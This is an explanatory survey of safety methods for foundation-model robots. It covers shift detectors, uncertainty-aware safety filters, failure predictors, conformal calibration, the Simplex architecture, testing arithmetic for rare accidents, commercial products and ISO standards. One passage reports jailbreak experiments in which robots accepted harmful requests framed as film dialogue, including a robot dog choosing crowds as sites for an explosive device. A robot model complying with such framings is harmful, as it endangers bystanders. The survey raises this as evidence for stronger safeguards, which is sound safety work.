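Researchers call an input out-of-distribution (OOD) if it is unlike those seen in training. But a new tablecloth can make every camera image unusual without making the robot less safe, while a greasy plate can look ordinary even though it is likely to slip. *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2021) proposes ignoring harmless changes like the tablecloth, by counting new conditions as OOD only if the robot performs worse on average under them than under its training conditions.

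Nobody can measure the true average cost under the training conditions, so the method starts with an upper bound on it. If each trial has a cost between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ:

true average cost ≤ average cost in training + √R

R decreases with more training environments and increases as training moves the policy further from its starting point. For an arm that learned to grasp 500 simulated mugs, with a cost of 1 for each failed grasp, the bound was 0.1 at 99 percent confidence.

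The robot then compares its average cost over n new trials with the bound. If the average exceeds the bound by τ, the chance of a result at least that bad under conditions no harder than training is at most exp(−2nτ²). Suppose the arm fails to grasp three of four new objects. Its average cost is 0.75, which is 0.65 above the bound, so the chance is at most exp(−2 × 4 × 0.65²), or about 0.03. That is below the usual 5 percent limit, so the detector reports a shift. If the arm fails to grasp only one of the four, the formula gives 0.84 and the detector reports nothing.

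When Farid and colleagues replaced the mugs with bowls, their detector flagged a shift after four bowls in simulation and three on a real arm. They also rearranged the obstacles for a simulated drone without making them harder to fly through. Their detector flagged 0.1 percent of these test sets, while two standard detectors that use the network's output scores flagged 98.6 and 100 percent. On a real drone, their detector flagged a strong wind from a fan. The wind did not appear in the policy's depth images, so a detector that used only the network's output would have missed it.

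The drawback is that the robot has to do badly before it gets a warning. Three failures may be acceptable if the robot is dropping bowls, but not if it is burning people's hands. Smaller increases in danger also take longer to detect. When the gaps between real obstacles were narrowed, the detector's result was still inconclusive after ten flights. Farid and colleagues suggest using predicted costs instead, so that the robot would not have to fail first.

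Later detectors try to predict failure while the robot is still working. In *VLA-Scope*, Zhu, Liu and Liu (2026) ran a VLA 1,400 times in simulated scenes with changes such as a different camera angle, lighting or layout. It succeeded 751 times, so a robot that stopped whenever something looked unusual would have abandoned many tasks it could finish. Their system first checks whether the opening image and instruction are unusual. If so, it estimates the risk of failure from the robot's movements and internal features. When one failed run and one successful run were picked at random, the estimate after 60 actions was higher for the failed run 85 percent of the time.

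The first check detected 85 percent of the altered scenes and wrongly flagged 6 percent of the ordinary ones. However, it detected only 61 percent of changed layouts, the change that more than doubled the collision rate in Cui and colleagues' tests. When the check misses a change, the system gives no risk estimate. The check also runs only once, so it can't detect a chair that someone moves halfway through the task.

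### Treating the unknown as a hazard

Latent safety filters predict failures inside a learned world model, which can wrongly predict a safe outcome for an unsafe action. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* describes a simulated car whose training data never showed it entering a forbidden area. When the world model predicted the result of driving in, the predicted car jumped to a safe place outside. A filter using that prediction would approve the action. Checking whether the predicted image looks familiar would not help much, because the false prediction looks like ordinary driving.

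The paper's filter, UNISafe, measures disagreement instead. Several small networks (five for a robot arm, ten for the car) start from different random weights and learn to predict the next latent state from the current state and action. Where there is plenty of data, they learn to make similar predictions. Elsewhere, nothing in the training makes them agree. The disagreement u is:

u = uncertainty of the combined prediction − average uncertainty of the separate predictions

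If every network predicts the same wide range of outcomes, the two terms are equal and u is zero. The outcome may be hard to predict, but the networks have learned how unpredictable it is. If each network predicts a different, narrow range, u is large.

UNISafe turns this number into a constraint by changing the safety margin:

new margin = min{ℓ(z), κ(ε − u)}

Here ℓ(z) is the original margin for visible failures, ε is the highest acceptable disagreement, and κ is a positive scaling factor. Suppose ℓ(z) is 0.4, ε is 0.5, the disagreement u is 0.8 and κ is 1. The new margin is −0.3, so the filter treats the state as a failure although nothing has visibly gone wrong. Because the reachability value uses this margin, the filter also steers the robot away from actions that would lead to unfamiliar situations later.

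Conformal prediction calculates the threshold ε from recordings held back from training. With 30 such recordings of an arm playing Jenga, a new recording of the same kind had at least a 90 percent chance of staying below ε in at least 90 percent of its steps. This limits false alarms but does not guarantee that the filter will detect any particular share of unfamiliar situations.

The table compares UNISafe with a latent filter that ignores disagreement.

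| Test | Ordinary latent filter | UNISafe |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated car, 181 difficult starts: stayed safe | 63% | 82% |
| Simulated arm pulling out a block: dropped or toppled blocks | 30% | 20% |
| Real arm, replays of 50 failed Jenga attempts: tower fell | 82% | 8% |

The Jenga result is the most striking. It shows that UNISafe prevents collapses, but because the recorded movements could not adapt to the filter's corrections, it doesn't show whether the robot could still finish its turn. In the block test, where the policy could adapt, safe success rose only from 68 to 72 percent, while unfinished attempts rose from 1 to 8 percent.

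UNISafe helped most when dangerous examples were scarce. With only ten random drives added to the car's safe recordings, UNISafe separated safe from unsafe states with 93 percent accuracy, compared with 79 percent for the ordinary filter. With 1,000 random drives, both reached 97 percent. Because the networks all learn from the same data, they can agree on a wrong prediction, which leaves UNISafe no disagreement to detect.

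### Signs that a policy is about to fail

A detector can also monitor the VLA itself. *SAFE* (2025) compared several signals in simulation, including on tasks the detectors were not trained on. The table shows how often each signal ranked a failed run as riskier than a successful one. Guessing would give 50 percent.

| Signal | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of the VLA's output tokens | 56% | 62% |
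| Variation among ten sampled actions | 71% | 71% |
| Distance of internal features from those in earlier runs | 81% | 74% |
| Small network trained on internal features | 81% | 78% |

The first row covers only the two VLAs that produce tokens, and for one of them the result on new tasks was barely better than guessing. A VLA can be confident about its next movement while carrying out the wrong plan. Sampling ten actions works better but makes one VLA take about 1.5 times as long and another more than twice as long. *SAFE*'s own method, the small network, adds less than a millisecond.

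*VLA-FAIL* (2026) detects failures by combining unusual internal features with inconsistencies between successive action plans, and its training needs no recordings of failures. *FailureSpot* (2026) scores each moment of a run to estimate when the failure began. An external monitor, such as a second vision-language model that checks the camera images, would not depend on the VLA's internal features. *SAFE* leaves such monitors out of its comparison and notes that querying a large model is computationally demanding for real-time control.

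A detector can rank complete runs well and still warn too late. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore counted an alarm as a success only if it came no later than the mistake. Their detector, VLA-TuG, learns from the part of each failed run before the mistake, because otherwise it might learn to recognize a dropped bowl instead of a loosening grip.

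The scores below are the share of failures each detector caught in time, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40 percent. When the test required a skill missing from the detector's training, VLA-TuG scored 39 percent and a version of *SAFE*'s detector scored 30 percent. On a real arm doing new tasks, they scored 26 and 25 percent. Flagging runs at random from the start would score 20 percent, so neither detector gave much useful warning on the real arm.

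All these detectors predict whether the robot will fail its task, not whether it will cause harm. A detector trained only on success and failure labels would treat the unsafe successes in Fan and colleagues' kitchen tests as good examples.

### Why a promised error rate can slip

UNISafe, SAFE and KnowNo all use conformal prediction to set a threshold with a guaranteed error rate. The guarantee requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, which means that they are equally likely to have come in any order. If all the calibration cases come from one kitchen and the new case comes from another, they are not exchangeable and the guarantee no longer applies.

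Suppose a detector's highest risk score in each successful run is spread evenly between 0 and 0.5. A threshold of 0.45 leaves the promised 90 percent of these runs without an alarm. The family then installs a colored lamp, which raises every score by 0.10 without affecting the robot's work. Successful runs that would have scored above 0.35 now trigger an alarm. These are 30 percent of the total, so coverage falls from 90 to 70 percent. If the lamp had lowered the scores instead, the detector would have raised fewer false alarms but missed more failures.

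Podolinsky and colleagues measured this effect with VLA-TuG over 14 runs, each with a different set of calibration data or new tasks.

| Promised limit on false alarms | False alarms, familiar tasks | False alarms, new tasks | Failures missed or detected late, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.3% | 15.6% | 64.7% |
| 20% | 19.2% | 37.2% | 38.2% |
| 30% | 28.6% | 56.9% | 22.7% |

The detector was supposed to leave 90 percent of successful runs without an alarm, but on new tasks it left only 84.4 percent. Despite the extra false alarms, it missed almost two thirds of the failures or detected them too late.

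Podolinsky and colleagues then used a stricter calibration method, which accepts a threshold only if the calibration data support, with 90 percent confidence, both a limit on false alarms and a minimum share of failures detected in time. When they required at most 20 percent false alarms and at least 35 percent timely detection, the method found a threshold in seven of the 14 runs. On familiar tasks, both requirements held in all seven. On new tasks, the false-alarm limit held in five and the detection minimum in four.

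The paper presents this as better reliability under shift, but the comparison favors the stricter method, which is judged only on the runs it accepted. On new tasks, it averaged 15.5 percent false alarms and 37.0 percent timely detection, almost the same as the 15.6 and 35.3 percent from ordinary calibration with a 10 percent limit. The stricter method seems to meet its guarantees more often because it leaves a wide margin, not because it makes VLA-TuG better at new tasks. Its refusal to give a threshold is still useful because developers learn before release that the detector can't meet their requirements.

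Even these error rates would cause problems in everyday use. Most alarms in this dataset were correct because more than half of the runs failed. If a household robot failed at only 20 of every 1,000 tasks, the stricter method's rates would produce about 7 timely warnings and 152 false alarms, and the family would soon learn to ignore the warnings.

Another remedy is to calibrate on varied data. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) added clutter, new objects and reworded instructions to the runs used to train and calibrate a detector. On a real arm controlled by π0, the average F1 score, which combines the share of failures detected with the share of alarms that are correct, rose from 0.41 to 0.54. But predicting failure every time would have scored 0.73, because so many runs failed. With a second VLA, the score rose from 0.75 to 0.81, slightly above the 0.77 for always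 predicting failure. Varied data can prepare a detector for changes that developers anticipate, but it doesn't restore the guarantee for other changes.

### Thresholds that adapt

Adaptive conformal methods keep adjusting the threshold while the robot is in use. Let a be the error rate currently used to set it. After each run that should have had no alarm, the method updates a:

a ← a + γ(0.10 − e)

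Here e is 1 if there was a false alarm and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. If γ is 0.01, a false alarm lowers a by 0.009, which makes the detector less sensitive. A run without a false alarm raises a by 0.001. These changes cancel out when one run in ten has a false alarm, so the long-run share of runs with false alarms approaches 10 percent even if the kitchen keeps changing.

The long-run guarantee can take many runs to become tight. With this step size and a starting value of 0.10, the average after 1,000 runs is guaranteed only to be within about 9 percentage points of the target. A larger step tightens the guarantee sooner but makes the threshold swing more after each result. Even when the average meets the target, many errors can occur in the first days after a change.

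The method also requires a record of which alarms were false. If the robot stops at every alarm, nobody finds out whether it would have succeeded. If the owner dismisses a justified alarm as false, the detector becomes less sensitive to the next real problem. Calibrating for missed hazards would be even harder, because an accident may be the only sign of a miss. Podolinsky and colleagues leave adaptation during use to future work. Computing time is not the obstacle, since VLA-TuG retrains in about 7 seconds and recalibrates in 2 milliseconds.

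### What the robot should do after an alarm

Like the ordinary latent filter, UNISafe replaces an unsafe action with one from the learned safety policy, but only if the networks agree closely enough about what the replacement would do. Otherwise, the robot halts and asks for a person. In the Jenga tests, the arm kept working when the target block had a new color and halted when the scene looked very different from its training.

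Halting is reasonable for an arm bolted to a table and holding a wooden block. If the arm is holding a hot pan over the edge of a counter, halting leaves the pan where a child could walk into it. A two-legged robot can't freeze, because it has to keep making small corrections to stay upright, and in the middle of a step it may have to put its foot down first. It has to give up the task while a separate controller keeps it balanced, and that controller must not depend on the component that has just become unreliable.

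The robot can prepare for this before it takes on a risk. Before lifting the pan, it could choose a clear, heatproof place to put it down, and refuse to lift the pan if there isn't one. Römer and colleagues' PACS filter applies a similar principle to braking. The chosen place could become unsafe, for instance if someone puts a shopping bag on it, so the robot would have to keep checking it with a sensor it can still trust.

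Podolinsky and colleagues suggest choosing the response according to the type of failure. Their detector, VLA-TuG, lists the three most likely types, and the robot could prepare for the riskiest of them by stopping, retrying or handing over to a person. In one demonstration, VLA-TuG paused a real arm that was about to miss a toy mushroom, the system moved the gripper closer, and the VLA then completed the grasp. The researchers did not measure how often such corrections work. On new tasks with the real arm, the detector's first guess at the type of failure was only 8 percent more accurate than always naming the most common type. The types describe how the task fails, so a missed grasp gets the same label whether the object is a sponge or a knife.

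Handing over to a person also takes time, and nobody may be at home. Until someone arrives, the robot needs a state it can safely stay in, such as standing with both feet on the floor and the pan on a trivet.

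## When does a robot need a safety layer outside its main model?

An alarm protects people only if some part of the robot can respond to it, and the main model may be the part that has just become unreliable. An external safety layer is a mechanism outside the main model that every command must pass through and that the model cannot switch off. Researchers disagree about whether every robot run by a foundation model needs one. The answer depends largely on how rare accidents must be, because testing a single network can rule out frequent accidents but not very rare ones.

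### Four premises for an external layer

Kim and colleagues argue that safety built into the model is structurally insufficient in open-ended surroundings. Some of their four premises support this conclusion better than others.

In a home, tasks, objects and people combine in more ways than developers can list, so nobody can specify or test every situation before release. A robot therefore needs protection while it runs, but this doesn't show whether that protection should be inside or outside the main model. An external layer is limited too, since engineers can't write a rule against a hazard they did not foresee.

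Severe failures are rare, so training data contain few of them, and training for good average results does little to prevent them. An external limit on motion does not need such examples, so an engineer can cap an arm's speed near people without ever recording an injury. An external check that is itself a learned network loses this advantage because it also needs examples of the hazard.

Safety requirements change, and a robot can't wait for retraining in the middle of a task. Kim and colleagues conclude that engineers must be able to update the safety checks separately from the main model. A single learned component could instead take the current rule as an input. Attempts at this have worked poorly so far, but that doesn't rule out a future system that works.

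The remaining premise is that if safety exists only inside the policy, a mistaken command goes straight to the motors. This follows from the design and needs no experiment. Every dangerous command therefore becomes a dangerous movement, but this doesn't show how often the policy gives one.

These premises make a good case that an external layer is useful. To show that it is necessary, Kim and colleagues would also have to show that developers can't make dangerous commands rare enough, or can't demonstrate that they have. They give no estimate of either. In their position paper, they call each hypothetical deployment example an existence proof of a failure that safety inside the model can't address. The example of the hot pan and the approaching child shows that such a failure could happen, but not that a well-trained policy would carry the pan into the child's path.

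Some of their criticisms of existing external checks also apply to their own proposal. They note that motion filters need an accurate model of the robot and a predefined set of unsafe states, and that language models used as judges can hallucinate. Using both kinds of check protects a robot against more hazards, but each check still has the same weaknesses.

Hardware can also make a safety layer unnecessary. A small, slow robot with weak motors can't hit anyone hard enough to injure them, whatever its software does. A safety layer is therefore most likely to be needed on robots that are strong or heavy, or that carry something hot or sharp.

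### The case for training safety into the policy

ShieldVLA runs as a single policy with no runtime shield. Tayal and Nambi object that existing filters act on a fixed policy without improving it. Such a policy keeps proposing the same unsafe movements for the filter to correct. A policy that has learned to stay away from a vase needs no correction near it, so it avoids intervention-induced shift and conflicts between separate limits. ShieldVLA also had a higher rate of safe success than the VisionCBF filter in all five test environments.

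However, Tayal and Nambi write that robots in safety-critical settings must satisfy safety constraints at all times, because a single collision can cause irreversible failure. ShieldVLA doesn't meet this stricter standard, since it still violated constraints in every test environment.

Stricter training can reduce violations, but it has a drawback. In the first SafeVLA preprint, Zhang and colleagues tested three limits on violations for the task of finding an object. They set each limit as a percentage of the violation total for the policy trained only for success.

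| Budget | Task success | Average cost per episode |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 86.8% | 5.9 |
| 20% | 86.5% | 1.9 |
| 10% | 82.2% | 1.2 |

Tightening the budget from 50 to 20 percent barely reduced task success. Tightening it again lowered success by about 4 points and still left more than one violation per episode. Three settings of one method can't show where the limit lies, but a household robot would need a violation rate far below the lowest one here.

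Zhang and colleagues tested their training only in simulation, and they wrote that reliable protection in the real world will require external measures such as physical barriers or filters. They offered no experiment to support this, but it is a notable concession from researchers who favor training safety into the policy.

The two positions are also fairly compatible. Kim and colleagues describe their guardrails as a complement to retraining, and want policies to learn not to propose actions the gates would reject. Huang and colleagues' tests support using both retraining and a filter, since even the retrained policies hit obstacles without the filter.

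### Safeguards that take context into account

In *Beyond alignment*, a *Science Robotics* paper, Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) argue for layered safeguards that account for the robot's situation. Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) describes the three lines of defense they recommend. Developers would give the model explicit rules, train on data that show when an action is safe or unsafe, and add safety checkpoints at several stages of the system. These checkpoints would not depend on the training.

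They emphasize context because robots rarely receive requests that are dangerous in every setting. A chatbot can refuse all requests for bomb-making instructions, but a robot pouring hot water makes much the same movement whether the water lands in a mug or on someone's hand. Banning pouring would make the robot useless without addressing the danger.

*AI robots can go rogue* (Barez, 2026) describes experiments in which researchers manipulated robots with text alone. The robots rejected openly malicious commands but complied when the researchers presented a request as film dialogue. In one trial, a commercial robot dog picked out crowds as places to put an explosive device. This is good evidence that training a language model to refuse harmful requests does not reliably protect people from a robot that uses it. The experiments tested deliberate misuse, though, and a robot may fail much less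 often when nobody is trying to trick it.

Barez, a co-author of the paper, concludes that safety should not depend on the AI being right. He proposes zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter, and a physical emergency brake. Both would protect against a sudden swing of the arm, whatever caused it, but they would not stop a robot dog from carrying a dangerous package toward a crowd, because the walk breaks no limit on distance or speed.

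A fixed zone would also stop a robot from handing someone a mug. If a vision-language model sets the size of the zone, the robot can be more helpful, but its safety again depends on a model that can be wrong. Engineers can limit the harm from the model's mistakes by letting it only make the robot more cautious. For instance, the model could widen the zone around a child or lower the speed limit near a hot pan, while a simple controller enforces a minimum distance and a maximum force that the model can't change.

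### How much testing a rare accident requires

Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) point out in *What “Safe Robot” Means* that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99 percent of the time still makes 100 mistakes a day. Most of those mistakes would be harmless, but severe accidents have to be far rarer, and showing that they are takes a very long time.

The usual starting point is the exponential model of reliability, which appears in the University of Illinois' *Simplicity to Control Complexity*. If accidents happen at a constant rate λ per hour, the chance of having none in t hours is

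R(t) = e^(−λt)

Suppose a robot has run for n hours without an accident. The 95 percent upper bound on its accident rate is the value of λ at which such a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

To show that a robot has fewer than one severe accident per million hours, a developer needs about three million hours of operation without one. Running day and night, a single robot would take 342 years and a fleet of 1,000 would take 125 days. One accident during that time would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million hours. A test of 200 episodes without an accident shows only that the accident rate is probably below 1.5 percent per episode.

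The calculation also assumes that the hours resemble later use. Three million hours in tidy test apartments say little about homes with toddlers.

Retraining makes the problem worse, because hours from earlier models no longer count directly. If the developer of the 1,000 robots releases a new model every 30 days, each version accumulates at most 720,000 hours. Even with no accidents, the bound for each version is 3/720,000, or about four accidents per million hours, so the fleet would never reach the target. Engineers could argue that most of the old evidence is still relevant after a small update, but they would need a reason to believe that the update did not change how the robots behave in rare situations.

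An external layer can reduce the amount of testing by splitting the problem in two. An accident then requires the policy to give a dangerous command and the layer to let it through:

accident rate = rate of dangerous commands × share that the layer misses

If the policy gives at most one dangerous command per 100 hours and the layer misses at most one in 10,000, the robot has at most one accident per million hours. A developer can support the first figure with 300 hours in which the policy gives no dangerous command. To support the second, the layer must stop 30,000 dangerous commands without a miss. Engineers can stage these with a dummy in place of a person, and at ten seconds each they take about 83 hours. Together the tests take less than 400 hours, while testing the accident rate directly would take three million. Each bound has 95 percent confidence, so the combined figure has at least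 90 percent.

After retraining the policy, the developer has to repeat the 300 hours of testing, but the safety layer's tests remain valid if the new policy's dangerous commands resemble those staged in the tests. This is the best argument that an external layer is necessary. Even if a single policy were safe enough, its developer could not demonstrate that before the next update.

The saving disappears if the layer can't detect some of the hazards. Suppose one dangerous command in 100 involves something its sensors can't measure, such as traces of peanut butter on a knife. The layer then misses at least 1 percent of dangerous commands, and the accident rate can be as high as one per 10,000 hours, 100 times the target. Staged tests would not reveal this unless the engineers thought to include such a hazard.

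### The Simplex architecture

Engineers faced a similar problem with complex control software long before robots used foundation models. In 2001, the computer scientist Lui Sha published the Simplex architecture, which Crenshaw (2008) describes as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

The architecture has three parts. An advanced controller does the normal work and may be too complex to verify. A simple safety controller can do much less, but engineers have proved that it keeps the machine safe. A decision module monitors the machine and transfers control to the safety controller when the advanced one is about to do something unsafe. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* argues that a simple, reliable core matters more than having many different components. This matters for robots whose planner and checker are both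 large models, because such models can make the same mistakes.

The decision module has to act before the robot is in danger. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) distinguishes admissible states, which currently break no safety limit, from recoverable states, from which the safety controller can keep the robot safe indefinitely. A robot moving quickly toward a wall a few centimeters away is in an admissible state but may no longer be able to stop in time.

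*Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) illustrates this with a ground rover whose safety controller simply brakes as hard as it can. Take a household robot with a top speed of 1 meter per second that can slow down by 1 meter per second every second. Its stopping distance is

v²/(2a) = 1²/(2 × 1) = 0.5 meters

If the decision module checks ten times per second, the robot can travel another 0.1 meters before the next check, so the module must switch to braking when an obstacle is 0.6 meters away. On a wet floor, where stopping takes one meter, the robot would still start braking at 0.6 meters and hit the obstacle at about 0.6 meters per second, even though every part worked as designed.

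A fixed margin like this is the simplest way to decide when to switch. The decision module can also simulate one step ahead, or calculate every state the machine could reach within that step and check that all of them are recoverable. These methods let the advanced controller work closer to the limit, but they need a good model of the machine.

The guarantee depends on four conditions:

- The safety controller must have a proven way to keep the machine safe.
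- The sensors must measure the quantities that determine whether a state is recoverable.
- The decision module must switch while the state is still recoverable.
- The safety controller and decision module must run correctly in every control cycle.

The last condition is easy to overlook. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the machine loses its protection if an operating system fault crashes either of these parts. A safety controller on the same computer as a VLA could therefore fail along with the VLA, even if the controller's own code has no bugs.

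Some designs relax the requirement for proof. In Black-Box Simplex (Mehmood, 2021), neither controller has to be verified. The backup controller supplies a sequence of future commands, and the decision module checks and stores it before relying on it. Römer and colleagues' PACS filter similarly keeps the last braking plan that passed its check. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes two schools that disagree about verifying the backup, one that verifies it thoroughly and one that assumes nothing about it. The paper's example of a simple backup is the safety controller in Auto GCAS, a predefined maneuver that rolls the aircraft and pulls up to keep it from flying into the ground.

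*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) applies Simplex to learned controllers and contrasts switching with shielding, in which the safety layer corrects individual commands but leaves the advanced controller in control. The control barrier filters used on robot arms are shields. Nakamura and colleagues' latent filter switches to a safety policy, as Simplex does, but it learns both the safety boundary and the backup policy from data, so it lacks the guarantee of a verified Simplex design.

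For household robots, the hardest condition to meet is often having a safe backup maneuver. An aircraft can almost always avoid hitting the ground by pulling up, but a robot holding a pan of hot oil has no single maneuver that is safe in every kitchen. Engineers may have to restrict the task to situations where a safe backup exists.

### What companies offer

In June 2026, the chipmaker NVIDIA launched Halos for Robotics, safety hardware and software for industrial robots, humanoids and mobile machines. The company says its IGX Thor computer runs the robot's AI and contains a "safety island", a separate processor with its own power, clock and connections. One version of the software splits the main computer into two isolated virtual machines. The AI runs in one under Linux, and safety-critical functions run in the other under QNX, an operating system with a long record in certified products.

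This addresses the Simplex requirement that the safety functions keep running when the AI crashes, but a robot maker still has to design those functions, including what the isolated processor should check and what it should do after detecting danger. NVIDIA offers one template, which uses cameras mounted around a workplace to detect people the robot's own sensors might miss, but few homes will have such cameras.

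NVIDIA describes the safety island as capable of SIL 3, the second-highest of four levels in IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics. That rating covers the hardware and its development process, and doesn't show whether a robot makes good decisions. At launch, the two versions of the core software were available for early access, and NVIDIA said its robotics middleware was not yet ready for safety applications. Agility, which makes the humanoid Digit, is building the platform into its system for detecting people in industrial workplaces.

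Certification can currently cover a robot's ability to detect nearby objects. Mantis Robotics (2026) announced that its MR-1, an industrial arm that works without a fence, had been certified to ISO 10218-1 and ISO 13849-1. The arm continuously monitors its surroundings for moving objects and adjusts its speed. The company states that all the arm's safety features meet performance level d, which means that a safety function fails dangerously less than once per million hours on average. Engineers calculate such figures from the parts' failure rates, the backup channels and the self-tests, so they don't have to run an arm for millions of hours. This method works for detecting that something is close, but there are no comparable failure rates for recognizing what an object is, such as whether a bowl is metal.

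### What the standards cover

ISO 10218 is the current standard for industrial robots, and ISO (2025) published a new edition of its first part in February 2025. Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* (2025) describes the edition as the first major revision since 2011. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control system working correctly, for example when a sensor has to stop an arm because a person comes near. The standard's scope excludes consumer products and service robots in places open to the public, so a household robot can't rely on it for certification.

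ISO is also preparing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that must balance actively, including many humanoids. In June 2026, ISO listed it as a committee draft under review. It covers workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, but not household robots, for which ISO points to other standards such as ISO 13482. ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다* (2026) reports that the committee hopes to publish the standard around May 2028.

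In the article, Carole Franklin of the Association for Advancing Automation says balancing robots need separate rules because, unlike most machines, they may fall when someone cuts the power. An emergency stop for a humanoid therefore can't simply cut the power.

Another set of documents, ISO/IEC TS 22440, covers AI in safety-related systems generally. Existing functional-safety standards do not fully address AI, according to BSI, the British standards body. The set was still in preparation in 2026. DIN, the German standards body, lists the first part, which contains the requirements, as a project. The comment period for the draft of the third part, which contains examples, closed on April 11, according to ISO/IEC. The first part covers both AI inside a safety function and safety functions without AI that guard a system using AI. ISO/IEC (2024) had already described both approaches in TR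 5469, an earlier technical report. The new scope therefore leaves room for a learned safety component, provided that developers can meet the requirements, and does not settle the dispute in favor of external layers.

### Conditions for needing an external layer

The more severe an accident is, the rarer it must be, and the more evidence a developer needs to show that it is rare enough. If a family can tolerate one nudged cup per 100 hours, 300 hours without a nudge are enough to show that a policy meets the limit, and the developer can repeat the test after every update. An external layer is then optional, and it may interrupt so many tasks that the family is better off without it. A blow to a child's head must be so rare that testing each new policy directly is impractical, so the robot needs an external layer unless it is too weak to cause the injury.

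How quickly harm could happen determines which kind of safety layer can help. Only a fast check on distance and speed can stop an arm that is swinging toward someone's face, but a slower model has time to examine a plan to use the microwave.

Whether an external layer is sufficient depends on whether it can measure the hazard. A sensor can measure the distance to a person without understanding the scene. If the layer needs a learned model to recognize the danger, it can still catch some of the policy's mistakes, but nobody can assume it will catch nearly all.

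| Hazard | Severity and speed | Can the layer measure it? | External layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudging a cup | Mild, fast | Yes | Optional |
| Swinging an arm toward a face | Severe, fast | Yes | Needed |
| A humanoid losing its balance near a child | Severe, fast | Yes | Needed, with a backup that doesn't just cut the power |
| Microwaving a metal bowl | Severe, slow enough to check first | Only if it recognizes the metal | Needed, but insufficient if it relies on recognition alone |
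| Using a peanut-butter knife for an allergic child's food | Severe, slow enough to check first | Not reliably, because traces may be invisible | Insufficient |
| Throwing away a child's drawing | Irreversible but not physically harmful, slow | No, because it depends on what the family wants | Insufficient |

When a safety layer isn't enough, developers can change the task so that a mistake does less harm. The family can keep a separate set of knives for the allergic child in a drawer the robot can't open. A robot that tidies the living room can put papers it is unsure about in a box for someone to sort in the evening, instead of deciding whether a drawing is rubbish.
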